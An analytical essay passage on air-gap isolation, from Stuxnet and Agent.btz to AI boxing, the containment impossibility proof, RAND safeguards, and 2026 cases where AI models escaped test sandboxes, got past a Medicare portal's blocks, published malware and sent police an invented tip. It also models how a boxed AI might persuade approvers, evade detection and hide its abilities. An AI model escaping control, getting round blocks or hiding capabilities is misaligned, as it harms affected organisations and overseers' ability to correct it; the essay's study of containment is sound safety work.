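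In 2007 an unidentified person submitted a copy of the first version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a public service that checks suspicious files, but no antivirus company understood what it was. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) later dated the start of its development to November 2005 or earlier. Later versions spread by themselves and behaved much more suspiciously, and a small Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, noticed one in June 2010. By the end of September, Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran.

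Langner argues that this spread happened because contractors carried the program from Natanz to their other customers, whose networks connected to still more companies. Popular accounts blame a programming error instead. The attackers could not have called off the campaign, because they had no way to disable the code on infected controllers. In August 2010 Iran also blocked the servers they were using to follow and update it.

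### The worm on American military networks

In October 2008, while Stuxnet was at work in Iran, a young NSA analyst noticed a signal coming from inside a classified US military network, where a program was trying to contact whoever had made it. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reports that the worm, Agent.btz, had reached both the Pentagon's network for secret material and another that carries top-secret intelligence.

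The worm spread between computers by copying itself onto thumb drives. Investigators thought somebody in Afghanistan had probably used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. They collected thousands of drives but never found the one that started the infection. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, gave a different account, in which a foreign intelligence service had put the code on a drive that somebody inserted in a laptop at a base in the Middle East. Daniel (2010), in *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures*, quotes him calling the incident "a significant compromise" of the classified networks.

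Shachtman (2010) reports in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* that some of the people who cleaned up the worm doubted that spies were behind it. Shachtman adds that it was a variant of an old worm that Symantec had rated as a very low risk. Lynn agreed that it was not the most capable threat, but said this showed how badly the Pentagon needed a new approach. The worm's weakness makes the case worse for premise 4, because the breach might not have required a very capable adversary.

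The clean-up took nearly 14 months. Strategic Command, which ran the nuclear forces and at the time also helped defend military networks, could not find out within a month how many computers the military had. Nakashima does not mention any infection of nuclear command systems, so the case is evidence about classified networks in general. Lynn later said that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", according to the Center for Homeland Defense and Security (CHDS). In September 2008, officials would therefore have included these networks in any list of isolated systems they believed to be secure.

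But isolation did limit the harm, and it seems to have kept secrets from getting out. The networks had very few links to the public internet, so the worm could not easily receive instructions or send anything out. Officials told Nakashima that they found no evidence that the worm had contacted its controllers or sent them any secrets.

### The ways across

In 2021 the security company ESET compared every publicly known set of malicious programs built to work across an air gap, and counted 17 over 15 years. All of them were used for spying, and at least one was also capable of sabotage. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap. Most infected an internet-connected computer first and waited for someone to plug in a drive that would later go into an isolated machine. A few had no online part, which suggests that the attackers had a person on site.

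In 2024 ESET described GoldenJackal, a spying group that had used USB drives to steal data from isolated computers. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that the group's targets have included governments in Europe and South Asia.

Drives are common in these cases because an isolated system still needs data. Banning them closes one route, but new equipment can also carry hostile code. Before Stuxnet, Iran's adversaries had sabotaged its nuclear programme by supplying it with doctored mechanical and electrical parts, and a foreign intelligence service reportedly tampered with Turkish power equipment at the Natanz pilot plant. Futter (2018), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an attacker could plant code in a nuclear-armed submarine while a shipyard is building or repairing it, but he cites no case of this happening.

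People with legitimate access are harder to guard against because the system cannot work without them. Some mean harm, and the defences the Pentagon added after the 2008 infection did not stop an army intelligence analyst from copying a huge number of classified documents for WikiLeaks. Langner thinks insiders who unknowingly help an attacker matter much more than malicious ones. Background checks would not catch an honest contractor with an infected laptop.

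The last group of methods uses the sound, heat, light and radio waves that computers give off. Researchers led by Mordechai Guri at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have shown many ways to send data across an air gap with these signals. ESET found no confirmed use of any of them in a real attack and advises defenders to deal with USB drives first, which is sensible for most organizations. The lack of confirmed attacks does less to show that the signals are harmless, because attackers who could rely on drives had little reason to try anything harder, and an attack without a drive would leave investigators less to find.

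### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

Published breaches make isolation look less effective than it is, because the public rarely hears about attacks that failed when nobody could get a drive into the building. One known failure occurred during the Stuxnet operation, when the first front company that Dutch intelligence created never got into Natanz because the way it was set up made the Iranians suspicious.

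Isolation's failure rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If the 17 programs in ESET's survey each represented one successful attack, the rate would be 85% for 20 attempts but 0.85% for 2,000. No public data shows whether the number of attempts was closer to 20 or 2,000. The survey also counts tools rather than successful attacks, and some tools may have broken into many networks and others into none.

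The number of successes is also uncertain, because some remain secret for a long time. In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne described Fast16, sabotage software used in 2005 that altered the results of precise engineering calculations without breaking anything. Security Boulevard's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* (2026) reports that the United States may have developed it. A month later, Symantec concluded that it was meant to corrupt simulations used in designing nuclear weapons, according to The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026).

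It is not clear whether the computers that Fast16 attacked had an air gap. But Fast16 went unexplained for 21 years, so there may be successful attacks on isolated systems that nobody has found. Attacks on isolated networks are particularly likely to go unnoticed because security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and a computer behind an air gap sends none.

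### What isolation costs an attacker

Isolation makes an attack take more time, people and equipment. In its 2024 statement *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe*, ESET said that breaking into an isolated network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one, and that only advanced groups have built tools for it. Nearly three years passed between the request for Dutch help and the reported first delivery of Stuxnet. Symantec estimated that the later version took five to ten core developers about six months, plus testers and managers, and that they needed a copy of the target's equipment to practise on. According to ProPublica, the United States tested the code on real centrifuges in secret government laboratories.

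Despite this effort, Stuxnet killed nobody and delayed Iran's programme by perhaps two years. Futter (2016), in his earlier paper *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, cites this limited damage as a reason to think talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" was probably exaggerated. The American naval officer Matt Caylor (2016) went further in *The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that American nuclear weapons "are not online", that their control systems are unlike any others, and that a Stuxnet-like attack on them would cost billions of dollars. That would rule out terrorists and criminals, leaving only states that already have nuclear weapons, and they would hesitate to do something so destabilizing.

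Langner disagrees with part of this. He accepts that Stuxnet required a state's resources, above all for intelligence, infiltration and testing, but he thinks attackers with less money could reuse its methods against ordinary factories and power stations in the West. Both may be right, because Caylor was writing about nuclear weapons and Langner about industry. An attacker can buy the same controller that a power station uses, but not the computers that control American warheads.

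Premise 4 is false as stated. States have got hostile code into isolated systems, and in 2008 a mediocre worm got in too. A weaker version is well supported: isolation makes break-ins slower and harder, and it limits what an intruder can do afterwards. This is enough to protect most systems from most people, but the argument from isolation depends on the stronger version, because its conclusion covers AI systems much more capable than any human attacker so far.

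Greater ability would reduce some obstacles to an attack more than others. Writing the code would probably become easy, since AI can already do hacking work that takes experts days. Information about the target would also be easier to get if an AI could take plans and passwords from the connected computers of suppliers and contractors. Caylor's argument about restraint might not apply, because an AI with no country to lose would have less to fear from retaliation.

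An AI could also try more often. If an attempt through one contractor has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But each extra attempt is another chance for somebody to notice. The quiet version of Stuxnet went unrecognized for years, while defenders caught the version that spread widely.

Three limits would still apply to a much more capable attacker. The first is the need for a carrier. Code cannot cross a true air gap until a person or a new part brings it, so an attack might wait weeks for a technician's next visit. The carrier need not be disloyal, or even know, as the contractors at Natanz showed. (Whether an AI could talk a guard into helping it is a separate problem, which matters more when the AI is the thing behind the barrier.)

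The second limit on these attacks is poor communication. About half of the programs in ESET's survey could only send stolen data out, so the attackers could not give the programs new instructions after infection. Stuxnet had to contain everything it needed, and if Iran had rearranged its centrifuges in a way the attackers had not foreseen, the first attack would have done nothing. A better planner would foresee more, but it still could not see a change made after the drive was plugged in.

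The third limit is the hardware. An industrial controller or a 1970s military computer could not run a large AI model, so an AI could not send in a copy of itself to adapt on the spot. It would have to send ordinary code, which, like Stuxnet, could not adjust to conditions its makers had not foreseen. This protection weakens as owners replace old machines with powerful modern servers.

Owners could make isolation stricter by refusing drives, visitors and new parts. No amount of intelligence would help an attacker that had no contact with the system. But the Pentagon's experience suggests that such strict rules may not last. In November 2008 it banned thumb drives department-wide. Officers in the field objected because they used them to download combat imagery and share reports, and in February 2010 the Pentagon began to allow the drives again.

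## Whether an advanced AI could itself be isolated

An air gap could also isolate the AI itself, an approach AI researchers call "boxing". Boxing is meant to prevent harm by leaving the AI no way to affect the outside world.

### The case for a box

Boxing is attractive mainly because a sealed box would work equally well whatever the AI's goals were. Much other safety work tries to give AI systems goals that people would approve of, but nobody can yet confirm that such training has succeeded. According to *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classes boxing among the ways of limiting what an AI can do, along with running it on inferior hardware and setting tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous.

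The owners of a boxed AI would also have some advantages that the Iranians at Natanz lacked. They could choose the building, hardware and staff before the AI existed, and they could cut its power. The AI would start without the intelligence services, money and agents that Stuxnet's makers had, and would know only what it had learned in training or what people had told it since.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, prominent critics of AI boxing, accept that total isolation is possible. They write that one could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never let anyone near them (*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page that accompanies their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). This is much stricter than an air gap.

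### Answers that people act on

Nobody would spend billions on an AI just to bury it. Soares and Yudkowsky call a buried AI "safe, but useless" and argue that its owners give up the safety as soon as they let it affect the world enough to be useful. Soares and Yudkowsky give the example of an AI that may talk to only one person. To build technology that no human could have invented, she would have to do many things she does not fully understand. The AI would then be acting on the world through her, even if she never released it.

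One proposed compromise is an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. In a 2012 analysis, Bostrom and his colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), a paper on the risks of reading messages from aliens, cites their work for the stronger claim that even well-designed boxes are "useless".

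In the paper's example, the message contains an AI, and scientists run it on an isolated computer on the moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. They still have to talk to it, since otherwise there would be no reason to run it. It offers a cure for cancer in the form of blueprints for microscopic robots, and the scientists have to decide whether to build and release machines they do not understand.

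An ordinary drug raises a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a company asks its isolated AI for a treatment for pancreatic cancer, and a technician brings out a page with a chemical structure and a recipe. Chemists can confirm that the recipe produces that structure. Trials can show whether tumours shrink and whether patients fall ill over the next few years. But if none of 3,000 trial patients suffers a particular harm, its rate could still be about one in a thousand, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases is about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). That rate would mean about a thousand cases among a million patients. The trials would reveal even less about harm that takes twenty years to appear.

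Doctors already prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and trials catch many of the bad ones. Trials might be worse at catching deliberate harm than a human chemist's mistakes, because an AI that understood biology much better than its owners, and wanted to harm them, might know which effects their tests would miss. Even so, a conventional drug reaches only the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw it. The microscopic robots would be far more dangerous if they could multiply after their release.

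Some answers are much easier to check than a drug. A computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, whoever or whatever found it. Another option, which Alfonseca and colleagues attribute to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, is to let the AI answer only yes or no. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from a list of about a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If chemists drew up the list themselves, the AI could not introduce a compound they had never considered, even though they might have built it to find one.

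The choice is therefore less stark than Soares and Yudkowsky suggest. Owners can get some value from an AI while keeping its influence small, especially if they ask for things people can check. Their objection is strongest for the uses that would best justify building a superintelligence, because people could not have found those answers themselves and cannot fully evaluate them.

### The box experiments

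In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test the claim, made by some defenders of boxing, that nothing an AI told them could make them release it. He would play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, with a defender of boxing as the "gatekeeper", and would pay the gatekeeper if he was still in the box at the end. Nathan Russell played in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out.

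Yudkowsky then wrote down rules. The person playing the AI cannot offer real money or make real threats, and cannot win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

People later offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play again. He won the first of three more games, lost the next two and stopped. Another player, who took up the game about ten years later, reported three wins and three losses by the end of 2013. Between them, the two players got out in six of eleven games.

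These results are weak evidence about real containment, and Yudkowsky himself calls them "strictly anecdotal". Because the players kept their conversations secret, nobody else can judge whether the winning arguments would have worked on a trained guard. The gatekeepers also knew that releasing a man playing an AI would hurt nobody. One gatekeeper who lost a game for a larger sum said he had deliberately been indifferent to the money because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky would win. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win, and Yudkowsky's two later defeats fit that view.

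*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a forum essay, compares the games with real prisons, where guards do not seem to release prisoners very often, even prisoners cleverer than they are. It expresses doubt that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of a cell in a few hours. This is a good reason to distrust a success rate of about half. But guards do not need prisoners' advice, so they can keep conversations short. The keepers of a boxed AI would consult it because they thought it knew more than they did.

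In some ways the games were harder for the AI than reality would be. A human played the AI, usually for a few hours. Yudkowsky's rules also counted only an open decision to release the AI as a win, so the AI did not win if the gatekeeper accepted a complicated blueprint that a real AI could have used to get free. The games therefore did not test the problem with the cancer drug, where nobody decides to release anything.

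*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides newer and better evidence on persuasion. In its four experiments, people chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The AI was more persuasive than human experts. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject. The experimenters registered their plans in advance and stopped the human persuaders from pasting in AI-written text.

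The experiments show that an AI need not be superintelligent to outdo expert persuaders, so designers who rely on guards to resist persuasion should not assume that the AI will have only human skill. They do not show that an AI could talk its way out of confinement, because changing a stranger's opinion is much easier than getting a trained guard to break a rule, and the participants had no reason to be wary.

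### What the 2021 proof rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that perfect containment is impossible in principle. Their proof concerns one kind of safeguard, a program called Harm(*R*, *D*) that predicts whether running a program *R* on an input *D* would harm people. For any *R* and *D*, Harm must finish and return TRUE if the run would cause harm and FALSE if it would not. Another program, Control, would then run *R* only if Harm returned FALSE. For a superintelligence, *D* would be the state of the world.

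The proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can predict which will happen for every program and input. If such a predictor existed, one could write a program that ran the predictor on its own code and then did the opposite, running forever if the prediction was "stops" and stopping if it was "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so the predictor cannot exist.

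Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would be a halting predictor in disguise:

1. Assume that Harm exists and gives the right answer for every program.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, does something that harms people.
3. *T* only calculates, so running it harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
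4. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. TRUE means that *T* stops, and FALSE means that it runs forever.
5. Harm has now solved the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

For example, *T* might search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous, Harm would have to determine whether such a number exists, a question that Christian Goldbach raised in 1742 and that mathematicians failed to answer for centuries. For every proposed checker, there is a *T* that poses an equally hard problem.

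To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. They reason that checking the superintelligence would then mean checking every program it might run, which no checker can do.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that nobody needs a checker for all programs. Engineers need to know about the particular program they are working on, and they routinely prove things about particular programs. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. The paper also points out that developers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

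Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They argue that people want a superintelligence for problems such as epidemics and climate change, which are too broad for the restricted programs that engineers can fully verify. This is a fair practical point, but it is not part of the proof. CSER's researchers accept that a complex AI could be very hard to predict, even if no theorem rules out predicting it.

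Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no method can check an arbitrary AI, and propose building AI systems that always stop after a finite number of steps. This removes the obstacle that Turing found but does not make the AI safe, since a program can do a great deal of harm before it stops.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that even a fixed, finite system may take impossibly long to check. He also argues that somebody might verify one version of an AI that rewrites itself, but no general method can establish that the next version will still be safe. He adds that an AI supervisor would not solve this, because any supervisor capable of the job would need checking too.

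These results do not apply to an air gap, because it is not a program and stops signals without predicting whether they are harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues count an AI as containable only if its operators can block it when it would do harm and let it act otherwise. The buried computer is safe but does not meet that definition, because the AI cannot act even when it would do no harm. Gumbau Mezquita therefore lists physical confinement as a separate option that gives up part of what the AI could do.

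The proof becomes relevant once the owners start letting answers out, because they then have to separate the harmful ones from the rest. It shows that no program can do this correctly in every case. But the owners can reject any answer they are unsure about, losing some good answers without letting a bad one through. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate solutions are possible and that people run billions of unproven programs in "practical safety". They doubt whether that experience carries over to superintelligence, and say that computability theory cannot settle the question. The proof therefore does not fully support the title of their paper.

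### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

RAND's Michael Vermeer, who led the search for an extinction scenario, has also looked for safeguards that would work against any intelligence. He and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their 2025 RAND paper of the same name, hypothesize that such safeguards are feasible. They aim to make an attack take more time and resources and to increase the chance that somebody notices it, but they do not claim that perfect containment is possible.

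The safeguards rely on three kinds of limit: some calculations take too long for any computer, a message cannot reveal information it does not contain, and changing anything in the physical world takes matter, energy and time.

In their main example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. AIvan's powers grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob add defences as they grow. They move their keys to equipment with no network connection and put it inside Faraday cages, metal enclosures that block radio waves. They adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a string of truly random characters as long as the message, which they combine with the message and never use again.

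Ordinary encryption relies on the time it takes to find the key. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 10⁵¹ years on average. But a superintelligence might find a faster method, and nobody has proved that none exists for the ciphers in common use. Even an unlimited intelligence couldn't break a properly used one-time pad. If AIvan intercepts ten scrambled letters, every possible ten-letter message corresponds to some key, and all the keys are equally likely, so AIvan can learn nothing from the letters except the message's length.

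AIvan's remaining option is to approach Alice or Bob, who both know the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a weakness in any security system, but they argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that each attempt may expose the attacker. They suggest requiring several people to authorize important actions, or dividing a secret so that no one person holds all of it.

Critics replied that people have already defeated several of the safeguards RAND considers promising. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and someone who can manipulate the staff can get around a Faraday cage or a cipher. The critics also doubted the value of limiting how much data can leave a system, because a harmful message may be short. They concluded that nobody should expect these safeguards to stop a superintelligence.

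That is a good argument against complacency, but people and procedures were mostly to blame for the past failures. Stuxnet, for instance, needed somebody to carry it in, and no one has ever decrypted a message encrypted with a correctly used one-time pad by mathematics alone. The critics and the RAND researchers therefore agree more than they first seem to, since both accept that the physical and mathematical limits are firm and that the people around them are the weak point.

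A slow connection can also keep an AI from being copied out of an isolated system, though it does little to limit what the AI tells the people reading the screen and cannot make those messages harmless. A large AI model might take up a terabyte (10¹² bytes), which would take about 32 years to copy at a thousand bytes a second. The same connection could carry a page of text in a few seconds.

The story of Alice and Bob fits the protection of a missile system or a power grid better than it fits a boxed AI. AIvan is an eavesdropper, and encryption is a good defence against eavesdroppers. A boxed AI sends the messages itself, and its owners want to read them, so encryption can't protect the owners from what the messages say. Physical shielding and the rule that several people must agree are more useful for boxing an AI.

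### Three approvers and a thousand attempts

Suppose that three people must all approve anything before it leaves the box, and that the AI can persuade each of them to approve something harmful with probability 0.1. If their decisions are independent, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is a hundredth of the probability with a single gatekeeper.

The AI may be able to try again, however. The chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is

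1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Two more approvers, equally hard to persuade and equally independent, would cut this to about 1%.

Detection can achieve as much without extra staff. Suppose that one failed attempt in ten leads somebody to report it, and that the owners then switch the AI off for good. Each attempt now has a 0.1% chance of success and a 9.99% chance of ending in a report, and otherwise the AI tries again. The chance that it succeeds before anyone reports it is

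0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0999) ≈ 0.01.

The risk falls from 63% to 1%, even though nine in ten failed attempts go unnoticed. This works only if the owners do stop. If they investigate, find nothing conclusive and turn a valuable machine back on, the AI gets another series of attempts.

Shared beliefs have the opposite effect. The three approvers may have had the same training, work for the same employer and hope for the same medical breakthrough, so an argument that persuades one is likely to persuade the others. Suppose that one attempt in twenty appeals to something all three believe, and that each of them then approves with probability 0.9. In the other attempts each approves with probability 0.058, which keeps the overall figure for each person at 0.1. The chance that all three approve is now

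0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.95 × 0.058³ ≈ 0.037.

This is 37 times the figure for independent approvers, although no individual approver is easier to persuade. Testing the approvers one at a time would not reveal the difference.

| How the approvers decide | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 1,000 succeeds, with no detection | The AI succeeds before anyone reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 63% | 1% |
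| With some shared beliefs | 3.7% | Almost 100% | 28% |
| Always alike | 10% | Almost 100% | 53% |

The last column again assumes that people report one failed attempt in ten. Three approvers are no better than one if they always make the same decision.

The numbers are invented, and treating every attempt as independent may be too pessimistic. The 0.1 might mean that one person in ten can be persuaded and the other nine would always refuse. A thousand attempts on the same three people would then be no more likely to succeed than one. But later attempts could also be more likely to succeed, because an AI could learn from its failures and people can tire. Staff rotation limits how long any one person spends with the AI, but it also gives the AI new people to try.

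For the cancer drug, the three approvers would be close to the bottom row of the table because they would all read the same trial results. If the trials missed a harm, even an honest, careful and stubborn committee would miss it too. Requiring more signatures helps against persuasion but does little against an error that nobody can see. The company would do better to have a separate laboratory test the drug by a different method, as the American warning system checks satellite data against radar data.

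### Limiting use, and what happens if the box fails

Owners could also reduce the number of attempts by using the AI less. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, calculates that if each use of a powerful AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error, its owners would have about a 90% chance of avoiding one over a thousand uses, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.905. Over a million uses, a tragic error would be practically certain. He thinks a limited number of answers might be enough to solve some very large problems.

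The calculation applies better to accidental harm than to deliberate harm. An AI waiting for a chance to do harm would not make errors at random. It could give 999 excellent answers, earn its owners' trust, and then do harm with the answer that mattered most. Turchin accepts that the approach is limited, and thinks a superintelligence could be unsafe to run even once, whatever the question.

Turchin therefore recommends boxing mainly for AI at about the human level, as one of several layers of defence modelled on those of a nuclear power plant. The owners would start with a design that fails safely. They would then limit the AI's abilities, prevent it from improving itself, and watch for the moment when it begins to work against them. Next they would isolate it, and if it still got out, they would turn to emergency measures. He lists more than 50 ideas and thinks that together they could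 have a fairly high probability of containing a human-level AI. That depends on the measures failing independently, which they would not do if they all relied on the same staff or software.

Whether an AI is human-level or superintelligent matters more for boxing than for most safety measures. Keepers who are about as clever as the AI can follow much of its reasoning, check many of its answers and recognize some attempts at manipulation. Each of these becomes harder as the AI improves, and the keepers may not know when the same box is no longer adequate. An AI that expected more freedom if it seemed harmless would also have a reason to hide its abilities.

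The emergency measures are probably the weakest layer. In a November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer examined technical tools for use against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. Drastic action could make it harder for the AI to multiply and coordinate, but it would also severely disrupt essential services and would probably not work completely, because the internet has so many alternative routes. Specialized programs to hunt down the AI are still speculative and could themselves get out of control. Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so the owners of a box would have to plan as if they could not undo its first serious failure.

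## How far developers isolate advanced AI in practice

The boxes described in the previous section are mostly proposals. Companies build advanced AI to sell it or use it themselves, and they isolate it only during parts of its training and for particular tests, if at all.

### Where a model runs

A trained model consists of weights, the billions of numbers a computer needs to run it. How well anyone can isolate a model depends on who holds the weights and what other systems the model can reach.

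| State of the model | What isolation is possible | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| In training or testing inside the company | Complete, if the work needs no live websites | Until staff put the model to work or the company sells it |
| On sale through the internet | The weights can stay on guarded servers, but answers go out to every customer | For the weights, until somebody steals them; for the answers, no time at all |
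| Working as an agent with live access to other systems | The operator can only limit which systems it reaches | No time at all while it works |
| Released for anyone to download | Each user can isolate one copy | Indefinitely for that copy, with no effect on the others |

One model can be in several of these states at once, and keeping a model off the market does not isolate it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a model that Anthropic had in August 2026 and planned to use only internally. It was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then the company's strongest product. A model used only internally can still reach the outside world, because employees run models as agents on the internet.

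A company that sells access to a model can at least switch it off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a more widely sold model, Claude Fable 5. Newsday reports that Anthropic had to withdraw both from all its customers. Anthropic later restored general access to Fable 5, and restored Mythos 5 for American organizations that the government had approved.

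Choosing customers carefully is a weaker control. Anthropic limited an earlier Mythos model to about 50 vetted partners, according to The Next Web. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House later said Mythos had reached a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access.

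A hospital could run a downloaded model on a computer with a true air gap, which it could not do with a model available only as an online service. But nobody can make everyone else who downloads the model isolate it too.

### Tests that reached the outside world

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work, while it was testing their hacking ability. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence agency, identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. OpenAI had put them in a sealed software sandbox, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw.

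In response to the disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organizations' systems during hacking tests. The same partner company had built all the tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published malicious software that was installed on 15 outside systems.

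Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in its September assessment it withdrew that judgement and said the models had also been reckless and biased in their reasoning. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the test with stronger evidence, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The models were trying to finish an exercise rather than escape, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them had pursued a goal of its own, worked with other agents or hidden what it had done.

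Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. That is almost certainly right, but the people running the tests thought the tests were isolated, just as Pentagon officials thought their classified networks were before 2008.

The best-known incident of the year involved an OpenAI agent that was meant to be online. On 18 June, the agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test when a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked some of its requests. The agent got round the blocks and read files that were not public. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it also wrote files to an internal server.

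OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The information it reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about how long the company had taken to report it. The government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had broken the law. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

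On 9 October Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a flaw in a university's server, obtained public data without paying the usual fee, and submitted forms on live websites, some of them run by federal, state and local agencies in the United States. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

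Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier hacking incidents. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police department had marked the tip as spam and never passed it on, but that it objected to an AI posing as a witness and called the two-month delay in reporting it unacceptable. The Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

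Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, abandoned some tests and moved others offline. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the suspension will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

Companies and officials mostly agreed that the Medicare and Philadelphia cases did little harm, but they disagreed about the delays in discovering and reporting them. Such delays matter a great deal for containment. In the previous section's example, detection greatly reduced the risk only because the owners switched the AI off at the first report. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and another 30 to tell the Australian government. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and about seven months to find the earliest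 of its four hacking incidents. These delays would have given an AI trying to establish itself on other computers weeks or months to do so.

The volume of records explains part of the delay. Anthropic's widest search covered 481 million transcripts. Automated monitors can read faster than people, but when Anthropic tested new ones on the old incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

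### What "offline" means in a test

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of each test. It now asks outside partners to run hacking tests without internet access by default and to check the setup before every evaluation. Partners should also ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test. They should make sure the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for other ways to finish it. During the test, a monitor should end any run that exceeds the permitted limits.

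Even this arrangement is not an air gap as Shirey defines it. The model runs on the developer's servers and the machines it practises on are in the partner's sandbox, so commands and results have to travel between them. Anthropic's rules allow one outside connection for this, to the model. To remove it, Anthropic would have to give the partner a copy of the weights or run the whole test on its own premises. Giving the partner the weights would isolate the test further but make the model easier to steal.

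Some tests need the internet. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* says AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access before the unauthorized actions that AISI reported in August. A simulated internet may not reveal how a model behaves on the real one. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents, two newer Claude models took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems.

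### Stolen weights

These precautions apply only to the copies a developer controls. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it on other computers without the developer's monitors, filters or off switch, and could connect it to anything. Isolating the original would not protect anyone from the stolen copy.

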